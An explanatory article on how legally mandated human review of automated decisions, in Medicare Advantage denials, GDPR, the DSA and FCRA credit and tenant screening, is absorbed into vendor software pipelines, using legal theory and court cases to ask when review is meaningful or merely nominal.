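# How legally required human review is absorbed into automated vendor systems

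## What do laws that require human review ask for?

A human review mandate is a legal duty to have a person examine a case before a decision takes effect, or when someone contests it. Lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have written such duties, or duties that come close, for credit files, background checks, social media posts and health insurance. Organisations often meet them by buying software and outsourced labour that do the work in bulk, which can reduce the person's part to a click or a signature. The laws differ a good deal in what they require of that person, and the US Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) does not mention a human reviewer.

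### One request, from intake to log

In an invented but ordinary case, a woman of 80 is about to leave hospital with a repaired hip, and her physician asks her insurer to cover a stay in a skilled nursing facility. The insurer runs a Medicare Advantage plan, a private plan that provides the benefits of Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for older people. It requires prior authorization, which means it will pay only if it approves the treatment beforehand. Some days later, the insurer sends a letter refusing to cover most of the stay.

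A vendor pipeline handles the case between the request and the letter. This chain of bought software and outsourced labour takes in the case, sorts it, recommends a result, records the review and sends the notice. The patient, her representative or a provider can file the request in speech or in writing, according to *Organization Determinations* by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge of the programme. A clerk or a program turns the request into fields, such as a diagnosis code and a number of days. Sorting software compares the fields with the plan's coverage criteria and approves requests that clearly meet them. Hers does not, so another program makes a recommendation. It predicts from the records of similar patients that she will need twelve days, and flags everything after that as unnecessary.

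The flagged case joins a review queue, where a physician sees it for the first time. *Medical Necessity Appropriateness Case Processing*, an insurer's policy on file with Louisiana's health department, lists what a physician reviewer can draw on: the terms of coverage, the clinical criteria, the medical evidence, the other levels of care available nearby, and whatever earlier staff gathered, "including rationale for prior review determinations". So the case already contains an earlier decision when the physician opens it. The physician may not work for the insurer. *Network Medica Review Appropriate Professionals for Delegated UM Cases*, filed with the same department, also requires licensed health professionals for reviews that an insurer has delegated.

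In the hypothetical case, the physician agrees with the recommendation and enters a code for "not medically necessary". Software turns the code into a paragraph, inserts it into a letter and sends the letter. The log records the physician's name, the code and the time.

Federal law requires human review at one point in this chain. Under *Organization determinations* in the Code of Federal Regulations, if a plan expects to deny all or part of a request on grounds of medical necessity, the decision "must be reviewed by a physician or other appropriate health care professional" before the plan issues it. The clinician's review therefore comes after the recommendation and before the denial letter. The rule doesn't require a clinician for intake, sorting or approvals.

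The steps without human review still shape what the reviewer can do. Clyde (2021) makes this point about content moderation in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*. Software flags posts that look suspect, removes some at once and passes others to human moderators, who never see the rest. The Medicare rule partly addresses this problem by requiring that every expected denial on medical necessity reach a clinician, but the twelve-day prediction is still in the file when the clinician opens it.

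### Sign-off, appeal and notice

Laws require human review at different points in the process. Some require sign-off before a decision, so nobody may issue the decision until a qualified person has examined the case. The Medicare rule requires this for medical necessity denials, which are refusals to pay because the care was not clinically needed. Since a 2023 rule change, the reviewer must also have expertise in the field of medicine relevant to the request, according to the American Hospital Association's *CMS Finalizes CY 2024 Medicare Advantage Rule* (2023). State lawmakers imposed similar duties long before the current software existed. A 1994 provision of the California Code (2020) sends claims contested on clinical grounds to a licensed provider "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues". Insurers copy the duty into their own manuals. For example, an Arkansas Health & Wellness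 policy reserves medical necessity denials for "appropriate practitioners".

Under review on appeal, a machine decides first and a person reviews the decision if someone objects. Two European laws largely work this way: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, in Article 22, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*; and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs online platforms, in Article 20 of the final text from the Council of the European Union.

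Laws that require notice and a chance to contest are less demanding. The organisation must tell people about a decision or a record and deal with their objections, but it chooses how. The FCRA is one such law, and its dispute rules are in the U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*.

These duties protect different people. Sign-off covers the patient who would never have complained. It also means one examination for every refusal, which is a lot of examinations. An appeal right reaches only those who use it, and they can use it only if somebody has told them that a decision exists and why. For this reason lawmakers often stack the duties. A platform that removes a post under the DSA must give the user a statement of reasons, including any use of automated means in taking the decision. The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform, and after that can go to a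 certified outside body, whose members' pay may not depend on the outcome. (The outside body cannot bind the platform.)

Article 22 of the GDPR is harder to classify, because human review can take place before or after the decision. It gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, one made with no meaningful human involvement, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. This right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, Article 22(3) guarantees human intervention and the chance to state one's view and contest the result. The lawyer Thomas Helbing explains in *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* that a decision falls outside the prohibition if a person reviewed the case beforehand, had the power to change the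 machine's result, and exercised that power. The right to intervention then doesn't apply, since the review has already happened. An organisation can therefore satisfy Article 22 with a reviewer afterwards or avoid it with a reviewer beforehand, and in both cases a great deal depends on what the reviewer does.

| Text | When the duty begins | Operative words | Who must act | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
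| FCRA dispute rules, U.S. Code | A consumer disputes an item in a credit file | "conduct a reasonable reinvestigation" | The credit bureau; no person named | Notice with a chance to contest |
| GDPR Article 22(3), *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* | A solely automated decision under the contract or consent exception | "the right to obtain human intervention" | A human on the organisation's side; no qualification stated | Review on appeal |
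| DSA Article 20(6), Council of the European Union | A user complains about a platform's decision | "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" | Qualified staff, as supervisors | Review on appeal |
| Medicare Advantage rule, Code of Federal Regulations | A plan expects to refuse on medical necessity | "must be reviewed by a physician or other appropriate health care professional" | A licensed clinician with relevant expertise | Sign-off before a decision |

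The US medical rules are the most exact about who the reviewer must be, and fairly exact about what the reviewer must consider. CMS reminded insurers in a memo, *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024), that a medical necessity decision must take into account the patient's history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. None of the four provisions in the table sets a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload, or requires proof that the reviewer opened the file.

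### No reviewer in the FCRA

The FCRA requires notices, a chance to respond and a reasonable reinvestigation. It does not name a human reviewer.

The notices are triggered by an adverse action, the US term for a decision against a person, such as refusing credit or a job. Someone who learns this way that a report contains a mistake can dispute it with the credit bureau. Within five business days, the bureau must send the dispute and all the relevant information it has received to the furnisher, which is the lender, debt collector or other company that supplied the item. The bureau has 30 days to finish investigating, or up to 45 if the consumer sends more material during that time. It must "review and consider all relevant information submitted by the consumer" and delete or correct whatever proves inaccurate, incomplete or impossible to verify. It must then report the result in writing within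 five business days of finishing. A consumer who still disagrees may add a short statement to the file.

A clerk could do each of these things. So could a program, at least on paper.

The section was less detailed when Congress enacted it in 1970, and required the bureau to "reinvestigate" within a reasonable period. Presumably nobody thought to add "by a person", because people did that work. The 1996 rewrite added a duty to consider the consumer's material. It also said that nationwide bureaus "shall implement an automated system" for furnishers to report corrections to the other bureaus. A bureau could not fairly read that order as permission to automate the inquiry itself, since it covers only the sharing of corrections, but the legislators who wrote it clearly regarded software as normal equipment for this work. Congress didn't add "reasonable" before "reinvestigation" until 2003. Because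 the law doesn't name a reviewer, consumers who want a person to look at their dispute have to argue that an inquiry without one was unreasonable, instead of simply asking who the reviewer was.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a credit bureau to delete a disputed item that it cannot verify. Article 22(3) of the GDPR guarantees human intervention but sets no default outcome if the reviewer finds nothing. A strict rule about outcomes might protect people better than a loose rule about reviewers, but only if "verify" means more than checking whether the furnisher's computer still holds the same record.

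### A person for each case, or a person over the system

The DSA does require human involvement, but lawyers disagree about what the people involved must do. In *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Griffin and Stallman argue that Article 20(6) does not require a human to look at every complaint, because staff can meet the duty to supervise by overseeing the automated system. They cite recital 58, part of the law's explanatory preamble, where "subject to human review" describes complaint-handling systems rather than individual complaints. They also think that having a person review every complaint would be bad policy. YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in three months, and even the fraction that users contest would overwhelm any workforce, leading moderators to approve the machine's decisions. Griffin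 and Stallman would prefer a smaller, better-paid staff to study representative samples of decisions and correct the system, with individual human review for users who could lose a whole account.

Schwemer and Koivisto (2025), in Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop*, read the same article as requiring a human case handler at the complaint stage. "Supervision" is a looser word than "review", which favours Griffin and Stallman's reading. But Article 20(6) also forbids decisions taken "solely on the basis of automated means", and those decisions are the platform's reasoned answers to particular complaints. An answer that no person handled seems unlikely to meet that condition just because an expert sampled other answers the month before. On the text alone, the case-by-case reading looks somewhat stronger.

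US regulators have tried requiring human review of both individual denials and the policies that produce them. The Medicare Advantage rule (Federal Register, 2023) kept the requirement that a clinician review each denial and added a committee that reviews those policies every year. The plan's medical director leads the committee, most of its members are practising physicians, and at least one of those physicians must be independent of the insurer. Since January 2024, a plan may use only prior authorization policies that its committee has approved.

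### Nominal and meaningful review

Nominal review is a recorded human sign-off with no real examination of the case. Review is meaningful when the reviewer has the information, time, skill and authority to reach a different result, and uses them. Helbing similarly reads Article 22 as requiring that the reviewer have the power to change the result and actually exercise it. The UK version of the GDPR, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A*, uses the phrase "meaningful human involvement".

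A reviewer can agree with the system and still meet the definition. In the case of the woman with the hip, one physician might read the therapist's notes, consider whether she can manage the stairs at home, and uphold the refusal. Another might click "agree" and take the next case. Both would leave a name, a code and a time in the log, and she would receive the same letter. The record that most pipelines are built to keep is not enough to tell these two reviews apart.

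How much the difference matters depends on why the lawmaker wanted a person involved. Griffin and Stallman borrow a list of possible reasons from the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and W. Nicholson Price. A human may be there to correct errors, give reasons, respect the dignity of those affected, carry the blame, deal with the public, or just keep a job. A signature is enough if the aim is to have someone to blame, but it doesn't help catch mistakes. Griffin and Stallman criticize the DSA for giving little guidance on which of these aims its complaint rules serve.

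Automating the work around a reviewer is not a problem in itself. Software that collects the records, checks that the forms are complete, finds the relevant coverage rule and drafts the letter leaves the judgment to the physician, and may well leave more time for it. CMS distinguished this from replacing the judgment, using an example close to the invented one. A plan may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will need care after hospital, but it may not end the care based on that prediction alone, because someone has to reassess the individual patient before the notice goes out.

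The line between helping a reviewer and making the decision is harder to see when software prepares what the reviewer reads. A program that condenses 200 pages of records into one doesn't decide coverage. But if it omits a therapist's note about the patient's trouble with stairs, the physician can read that page carefully, have all the authority the law requires, and still have no way to reach the opposite decision.

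## Why do organisations hand the review step to vendors?

Reading a file carefully takes time, and when the law requires human review, that time is multiplied by the number of cases. An organisation with a few dozen cases a month can manage the extra work. One with a hundred thousand has to hire a large department, pay someone else to do the reviews, or make each review shorter. Vendors can offer to take over the reviews and make each one shorter.

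### The arithmetic of a review queue

A hypothetical insurer has 100,000 requests to decide every month. Suppose a reviewer needs ten minutes for each: three to find the records, four to read them, two to compare them with the coverage rule and decide, and one to write down the reasons. The reviews would take about 16,700 hours a month, so the insurer would need about 119 reviewers working 140 hours each. At 30 seconds a case, the reviews would take about 830 hours, and the insurer would need six reviewers.

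A vendor can sell any product that cuts the number of reviewers the insurer needs from 119 towards six, and some of these products are good. Software that finds the records and drafts the reasons saves four minutes per case, while the reviewer still reads the records and makes the decision. If the software also approves the 80,000 easiest requests, people need to look at only the other 20,000. The table adds a labour cost of $60 an hour, or $1 a minute, which is also invented.

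| Arrangement (all figures invented) | Hours a month | Reviewers | Labour cost a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person spends ten minutes on every case | 16,700 | 119 | $1,000,000 |
| Software finds records and drafts reasons; a person spends six minutes on every case | 10,000 | 71 | $600,000 |
| Software also approves 80,000 easy cases; a person spends six minutes on each of the rest | 2,000 | 14 | $120,000 |
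| A person spends 30 seconds on every case | 830 | 6 | $50,000 |

So the insurer can make most of the saving without making the review worse, provided that most cases are easy and the law lets software approve them, as the Medicare rule does. Sorting helps much less if the law requires a person to review every case, because the insurer can then cut its reviewers from 71 to six only if they stop reading the cases.

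The contract affects how carefully reviewers work as much as the software does. Suppose a vendor charges $2 a case for 100,000 cases a month, and its software approves the 80,000 easy ones. If its reviewers spend six minutes on each of the other 20,000, labour costs $120,000 and the vendor keeps $80,000. If they spend 30 seconds, labour costs $10,000 and the vendor keeps $190,000, and it has still fulfilled the contract. A speed target, such as an answer within 24 hours, also encourages quick reviews. The vendor also makes more when reviewers agree with the software, because it earns $2 either way, and agreeing may take only a click while disagreeing means writing a paragraph and perhaps ringing the hospital.

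The insurer could pay extra for careful review, but it would struggle to tell whether it got it. It can see the price and the turnaround time, but the audit log doesn't show whether anyone read the file. A vendor that insisted on six minutes would look slower and more expensive than its rivals and produce nearly the same log. Hourly fees, or a bonus for each error caught, would weaken the incentive to rush. The arithmetic shows only that this incentive exists, and how far vendors act on it will vary by industry.

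### What the vendors get right

Organisations also have better reasons for outsourcing review. They can have very many cases to handle, as YouTube's removals show, and deadlines to meet. A credit bureau's 30-day limit stays the same however many disputes arrive that month. If requests to the invented insurer rose by half, it would need another 60 reviewers to keep giving each case ten minutes, and it could hardly recruit and train them in time. A vendor with several clients can move people from a quiet queue to a busy one.

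Organisations also use vendor systems for consistency. A large group of reviewers will not all decide the same file the same way, which is unfair to people whose files go to stricter reviewers. Software applies one criterion to everyone. If that criterion is wrong, it's wrong for everyone, but someone can find and correct the mistake in one place.

Smaller organisations may have no realistic alternative to a vendor. Building a system in-house takes technical staff, salaries and time, as the law professor Ari Waldman points out in ProMarket's *When We Outsource Privacy Compliance We May Undermine Privacy Protection*. Waldman criticises the industry but accepts that outside experts can do things a start-up can't, and that their platforms can give a company the information it needs to comply. Even with bought software, most firms have to spend time and money on testing it and training people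 to use it, according to NYU's *Compliance Personnel*.

Some tools probably do leave reviewers with a better queue. Sphinx's *Does Automated Compliance Reduce Regulatory Risk?*, an article on a vendor's own site, cites a KPMG figure that AI reduced false alarms in money-laundering checks by 50 to 70 percent, which would give reviewers more time for the cases that matter. It also cites McKinsey for savings of 30 to 50 percent in the running costs of compliance. Its two caveats are unusually frank for sales material. Firms that automate early tend to be better run to begin with, which makes the results of automation look better than they are. And a drop in audit findings may only mean that the new system defines risk more narrowly than the manual programme did. The second caveat also applies to human review, because a pipeline that never shows reviewers the awkward cases will report very few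 problems.

Cheaper software could increase the pressure on the reviewer. *Toward Compliance Zero* (Ohm, 2025) discusses AI and the vanishing costs of regulatory compliance. If the costs of intake, sorting and letter-writing do fall close to zero, the reviewer's time will make up most of the remaining bill and be the obvious thing to cut next.

### How a duty becomes a product

Before a vendor can sell software to handle a duty such as "consider this patient's circumstances", its designers have to turn the duty into codes and fields. For the woman with the repaired hip, one field might record whether she lives alone, yes or no. The stairs at her house go into a free-text box, if there is one. US credit bureaus face the same problem when they pass consumers' disputes to lenders as codes through a shared system called e-OSCAR. The loss is greatest where the law sets a standard of conduct. According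 to NYU's article, automation may undermine standards such as fair dealing and fiduciary obligations (duties to act in a client's interest) if regulators and compliance staff try to imitate them with small data points and fixed rules of thumb.

Once a case is recorded as fields, software can score and sort it. Somebody must set the threshold score above which a case goes to a person, and that choice also determines how many reviewers the organisation needs. If the reviewers fall behind, management can hire more of them or raise the threshold, which takes an afternoon.

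The software then fills in a recommendation before the reviewer opens the case, so the reviewer only has to decide whether to object, rather than form their own view as they would with a blank form. People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which is known as automation bias.

Cases with the same codes and the same recommendation look alike on the screen, so the next step is to group them. Grouping can help a reviewer deal quickly and consistently with, for example, 50 requests that all lack the same test result. But if one click closes all 50, the log shows 50 reviews, and nobody can tell afterwards how long each one took. The dispute over PxDx, a system that the insurer Cigna used for medical claims, centres on sign-off in batches.

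By this point the work has become simple enough to outsource. Reviewers no longer need to know the health plan, the local hospitals or the physician they are phoning, only to have a login and, in medicine, a licence, so the vendor can use contractors. An outside reviewer may be as skilled as an employee but is less likely to have a say in the thresholds or to know whom to tell when the same mistake recurs.

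Last, the log serves as proof of compliance. Hillary (2025), in *Automate Your Governance, Risk and Compliance Processes*, recalls when staff prepared for audits by collecting screenshots and filling in spreadsheets by hand. Software now gathers such records as the work is done, which is a real improvement. Vendors also sell the reassurance that comes with these records. *The Role of Technology in Compliance Risk Management*, by the industry analyst GRC 20/20, lists approval workflows as a feature of compliance software, along with dashboards to assure executives and the board that they are meeting their obligations.

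Interviews in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) make it fairly clear that companies want the records to protect themselves. A compliance executive in New York said that "we document everything so we have a log when someone comes after us", and 11 of the 13 privacy compliance professionals interviewed agreed. The sample is small and comes from privacy compliance rather than case review. Keeping records is reasonable, and the GDPR requires some of them, but it becomes a problem when an outsider accepts the record instead of checking the work it describes. Waldman gives an example from 2011, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered Google to undergo regular outside assessments of its privacy programme. The first assessor concluded that Google had a process for identifying privacy risks, and cited Google's own answers to the assessor's questions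 as evidence.

### Four theories of what goes wrong

Lauren Edelman, who studied how employers respond to civil rights law, had a name for this pattern: legal endogeneity. It means that organisations shape the content of the law that governs them. Waldman sets out Edelman's account in six stages:

1. Legislators pass a law that is vague, or mostly about procedure.
2. Lawyers and personnel managers inside companies interpret it, largely as a risk of lawsuits.
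3. They create structures that look lawful, such as policies, grievance procedures and diversity offices.
4. Those structures become the place where the company works out, day by day, what the law means.
5. The company uses them to fend off employees who complain.
6. Judges begin to defer to them. At first they merely mention the structures, then they treat them as evidence, and in the end the mere existence of a policy persuades them that the company did not discriminate.

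*When organizations rule*, an empirical study of the process by Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, found that grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies had become symbols of compliance, first inside organisations, and that such structures influence what judges regard as compliance. The Supreme Court reinforced this in *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* (1998), which gave employers a defence to some harassment claims if they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the employee had unreasonably failed to use the procedures available.

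Applied to human review, Edelman's theory predicts that courts will gradually ask less about what the reviewer did and more about whether the company has a workflow, a training course and a complete log. The laws are vague enough to allow this. Congress did not define a "reasonable" reinvestigation, and Article 22 does not specify what human intervention involves. It would count against the theory if judges and regulators kept asking how long reviewers spent and how often they changed the machine's recommendation (the override rate), and penalised companies even when their paperwork was in order.

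Some evidence suggests that regulators examine how compliance systems work in practice. In 2021 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, set up procedures for examining companies' information technology, including their compliance systems. According to Bloomberg Law's *Banks’ Reliance on Automated Compliance Systems Draws CFPB’s Eyes* (2023), Wells Fargo and the financial technology company Hello Digit were among the firms that then faced enforcement or critical reports over failures in automated compliance and consumer response systems. One agency's scrutiny doesn't refute a theory that is mainly about courts, but it shows that officials can resist deferring. Edelman's theory also allows that some structures work. A grievance procedure or a review queue does some good if the people running it take it seriously.

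Kenneth Bamberger, a legal scholar, places the problem earlier, in the writing of the code. Bamberger's *Technologies of Compliance* is about the risk-management software that banks used before the 2008 financial crisis. According to Caroline Bradley's 2009 review in Jotwell, it argues that programmers who automate a legal duty have to interpret it. Regulators may have deliberately written a broad principle, but the software needs a rule, so the programmers write one. The bank's managers may not fully understand their interpretation, and regulators may not see it at all. On this view, a review can fail even if the reviewer is careful and the judge is sceptical, because the software has already narrowed the question.

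This is the easiest of the four theories to test. Researchers could give the same difficult cases to the pipeline and to independent experts who apply the law's own words, then compare the results. If the results match, or if regulators can read and correct the pipeline's criteria, Bamberger's worry is much weaker. Bamberger would keep automation, but recommends more transparency, better technical skills among regulators and a recognised place for human judgment.

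Waldman's own theory draws on both and adds the role of the market. Privacy law grew quickly in the late 2010s, and a trade association's count of companies selling privacy technology rose from 51 to 192 in about a year. Many of these companies built their products without input from privacy lawyers. One had 13 employees, none of them a lawyer, and advertised easy compliance with "any data-related legislation". By Waldman's count, almost 72 percent of vendors at some point presented their products as achieving GDPR compliance in general, though most had designed them for no more than two or three of its requirements. Waldman expects vendors to build in only the parts of a law that are easy to code, and anxious customers to believe that the product covers the whole law.

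The easy parts of human review are the name, the code and the time. Waldman's complaint about missing expertise fits medical review less well, because the law puts a clinician at the end of the pipeline, though it may still hold for whoever designed the earlier steps. A fair test of whether outsourcing is to blame would compare vendors with organisations that do the work themselves. If in-house reviewers handle similar cases just as hastily, and appeals reverse their decisions just as often, the cause is the caseload rather than outsourcing. Waldman's interviews give some reason to suspect this. A former Google employee remembered a manager saying of the company's in-house privacy team that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead".

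The fourth theory is about who takes the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the person in an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's main cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they misjudged the situation and crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. News reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion and gave less space to the manufacturer, which already knew that ice could block the sensors and had begun replacing them. The rules for certifying autopilots made blaming the pilots likely. Under the rules, an autopilot works correctly if it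 gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed. A vendor whose software only "recommends" is in a similar position, because on paper a physician makes every decision to refuse treatment.

Elish also describes a case in which the blame fell on the manufacturer instead of the technicians. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses. The technicians had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had already traced the fault by the time the public heard about the accidents, almost two years after the first overdose. Elish infers that moral crumple zones are most likely to form right after a highly publicised accident.

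Wrongly refused claims rarely make the news individually and tend to come to light slowly, through appeals and lawsuits, so they resemble the Therac-25 accidents more than the crash of Flight 447. Elish's conditions suggest that a reviewer will take the blame for a single notorious case, but that the company will find blame harder to escape once a pattern emerges across thousands of claims. If courts and licensing boards pursued individual reviewers even over such patterns, the crumple zone would cover more situations than Elish's cases suggest. The theory would explain little about human review if they pursued insurers and vendors even in the notorious cases.

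## What happened to the checks in US credit and background reporting?

The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives people two chances to avoid losing a job, a home or a loan because of a false record. An employer must show applicants a background report before rejecting them because of it, and anyone can dispute an item in their credit file. Both checks work only if someone is willing to look at the record again. Screening companies and credit bureaus automated most of that work years ago, and in the lawsuits that followed, their clerks and managers testified about how the automated process works.

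### Notice before and after a refusal

An employer that plans to reject an applicant because of a background report must first send the applicant a copy of the report and a written summary of their rights. It must then wait, so that the applicant can point out a mistake. Congress didn't say how long, and many employers wait five business days. If the employer still wants to reject the applicant, it sends a final notice that names the company that produced the report and explains how to get a free copy and dispute it. The notice must also state that the company did not make the decision and cannot give the reasons for it.

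Landlords and lenders only have to send the final notice. Lenders also owe the applicant the specific, principal reasons for a refusal, such as too little income for the loan, under a separate law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A program may choose those reasons and write the letter. (In Europe, Article 22 of the GDPR can restrict the automated score itself.)

A lender whose model uses hundreds of variables may not know its principal reason for denying credit. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took the position that a complex model doesn't excuse a vague explanation. In a second circular in 2023, it told lenders not to tick the closest reason on the official sample form if that wasn't the real one.

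The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents on May 12, 2025, including both circulars. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists the 2022 circular, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules* (2025) lists the 2023 one. The withdrawal is not necessarily permanent, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*. The National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation* notes that the withdrawal notice didn't question the content of any of the documents. The Act and its regulation still require lenders to give specific reasons, but a rejected borrower can no longer cite the CFPB's reading of that duty as current policy.

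### When the vendor grades the applicant

An employer that hires thousands of people rarely reads their background reports one by one. It can give a screening company its rules in advance, such as no theft in the past seven years. The company compares each record with the rules, grades the applicant and sends letters in the employer's name. The law requires applicants to receive a copy of their report before the decision, but this arrangement makes it hard to say when the decision happens.

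The plaintiffs in *Goode v. LexisNexis* argued that the decision against them was made when LexisNexis graded them. LexisNexis ran Esteem, a database of incident reports about employees, including statements in which they admitted wrongdoing. After a 2008 incident at the retailer Forman Mills, Keesha Goode received a warning letter in 2009 concerning another retailer, Family Dollar. According to Midpage's *Goode v. LexisNexis Risk & Information Analytics Group, Inc*, the plaintiffs alleged that LexisNexis graded people before sending them letters on the employer's letterhead. Goode's letter included a report, but neither she nor the employer received the admission statement.

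LexisNexis argued that only the employer had to send the report before acting, and that the employer's agent could not be liable, Courthouse News reported. Judge Jan DuBois let the claim proceed in 2012 because the plaintiffs had adequately alleged that the grade "noncompetitive", which LexisNexis gave before any notice went out, was itself an adverse action. The judge was ruling on the complaint, before trial, and did not decide whether LexisNexis had broken the law.

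In 2016, a court reached the opposite conclusion about Family Dollar's own use of such codes. Certiphi, itself a screening business, describes the ruling in *Court Rules Automatic Scoring of Background Check Does Not Constitute Adverse Action*. The court held that the code "not recommended" showed only the "formation of intent" to reject someone. The adverse action came later, so the notices were in time.

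Which view is right depends on whether someone at the employer reads applicants' objections before the final letter goes out and sometimes hires them anyway. If so, the grade is provisional and the waiting period serves its purpose, but if the letter goes out automatically after five days, the grade is in fact the final decision. An employer could show which is the case by counting how many people with a failing grade it hired.

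Midpage's *Moore v. Rite Aid Hdqtrs* summarises a later case in which the plaintiff complained that Rite Aid hadn't handed over the admission statement behind an Esteem report. The court dismissed that claim because Rite Aid had never received the statement. An employer that gets less evidence from its vendor therefore has less to review and less to show the applicant.

Front-line staff may know even less. Asurint's *Recent Lawsuit Spotlights Adverse Action and Adjudication Practices* (2022) reproduces a text message that an employee of a national retailer allegedly sent to a rejected applicant, whose report included someone else's felony conviction. The message read, "I don't know what goes into the decision".

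### The CrimSAFE tenant screen

Landlords use similar software, such as CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions' CrimSAFE, which searches criminal records from more than 800 jurisdictions. The Second Circuit's *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026) describes how it works. The landlord chooses which offences count, whether a charge without a conviction is enough, and how far back to look, up to 99 years for convictions and seven for charges. CrimSAFE returns a "lease decision" and can draft the rejection letter. The landlord can also hide the records from staff at the building, who then see only whether the search found anything.

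In April 2016, Carmen Arroyo asked to move to a larger apartment in her building in Connecticut so that her son Mikhail, who had suffered a severe brain injury, could live with her. The property manager, WinnResidential, ran CoreLogic's check on him, which returned "Record(s) Found" and a default instruction to "verify the applicability of these records to your applicant". The leasing agent couldn't do that because WinnResidential had hidden the details from building staff. Its executives reasonably worried that staff who earned commission would let it influence their decisions. The agent told Arroyo that her son couldn't move in and gave her CoreLogic's phone number.

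CoreLogic wouldn't release the file. It asked for a power of attorney, which Mikhail no longer had the capacity to grant, and later for a copy of Arroyo's conservatorship certificate with a visible seal. Arroyo learned only in December, from WinnResidential, that the record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania. By the following April, the charge was gone. In June 2017, ten days after a hearing before the state's human rights commission, WinnResidential let Mikhail move in. It had told the commission that it did not know "the facts behind the criminal background findings" because it trusted CoreLogic's reports. CoreLogic maintained that the landlord made the decision.

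Arroyo and a local housing group sued CoreLogic for discrimination under the Fair Housing Act, and for withholding the file. A trial judge held in 2023 that the Act didn't cover CoreLogic, but awarded $1,000 plus punitive damages over the file. On appeal, the US government argued that a screening company can violate the Act without making the final decision, as Law360 (2023) reported. The appeals court accepted this in principle in February 2026. But it ruled for CoreLogic, finding that the company had not directly caused the refusal because WinnResidential had chosen the settings, decided who could see the records and made the decision. It also reversed the award over the file, since Arroyo had never sent a copy with a visible seal.

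Arroyo's lawyers had relied on a rule from employment law, under which an employer can be liable if an unbiased manager fires someone because of a biased supervisor's false complaints. The judges answered that this rule applies only when the decision-maker acts as a "mere conduit" for somebody else, and the screening policy was WinnResidential's own.

The decision leaves landlords open to liability, and Arroyo had already settled with WinnResidential. It would also protect a vendor less if the vendor wrote the rules itself or withheld records from its customers, whereas CrimSAFE shows users the full record by default. But the judges counted the "verify" message in CoreLogic's favour even though the agent ignored it and couldn't have followed it. Edelman's theory predicts that judges will treat such structures as evidence. Here they did so when deciding who caused the refusal, without needing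 to ask whether anyone had reviewed the record.

### One dispute through e-OSCAR

Nearly every dispute that a credit bureau passes to a furnisher goes through e-OSCAR, a web system that the three big bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion) created with a smaller one, Innovis. *Automated Injustice* (Wu, 2009) uses court records to trace how disputes are handled in e-OSCAR. Wu wrote it for the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, but much of the study's evidence is sworn testimony from the bureaus' own staff.

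In one case, Michael Karmolinski paid off a credit card debt in June 2002, but Citibank, which had taken over the lender, kept reporting that he owed money. He wrote to TransUnion in April 2004 with a copy of the cheque, and again in September with a letter from the debt collector confirming the payment.

At the bureau, a clerk opens such a letter on a screen, finds the account and picks a two- or three-digit code for the complaint from a menu of 26, such as "Not his/hers". Five codes covered 84% of disputes, and one of them meant only that the consumer claimed the information was inaccurate. The code goes into an ACDV, the electronic form that carries the dispute to the furnisher. The form also identifies the consumer and has room for a line or so of free text, which the bureaus used in about 30% of disputes. In Karmolinski's case, the text in September was "Claims company will change. Verify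 all account information." It left out that he had paid. TransUnion didn't forward the cheque or the letter, and told him it couldn't accept the letter because it was over a year old and not from Citibank.

An employee of the furnisher often just compares the form with the company's own computer records. If those records contain the mistake, the comparison confirms it. A Capital One employee testified that the bureaus had told staff to "make our system look like your system" and had discouraged them from pulling old statements. Citibank verified the debt after both of Karmolinski's disputes, and TransUnion kept it on his file. The entry was gone a few weeks after he sued.

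Even the clerk may not see a dispute filed online. Wu found that when the consumer ticks a box, the system converts the choice into a code and sends it to the furnisher.

### What counts as "verified"

The bureau needs some of its 30 days at the start and end of the investigation. Furnishers get 24 to 25 days on average, according to Joel Strickland, e-OSCAR's director of client relations, in *Resolving FCRA Disputes With e-OSCAR* (2024), a podcast by the law firm Troutman Pepper. If the furnisher doesn't answer, the bureau must delete the item.

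This default favours the consumer, and it sometimes works. The debt buyer Cavalry Investments reported a debt that Steven Rosenberg denied owing. The debt would have been about 20 years old, far past the seven-year limit for most debts. When Equifax asked Cavalry to confirm two dates, Cavalry "verified" the account but left the dates out, and the entry came off Rosenberg's file.

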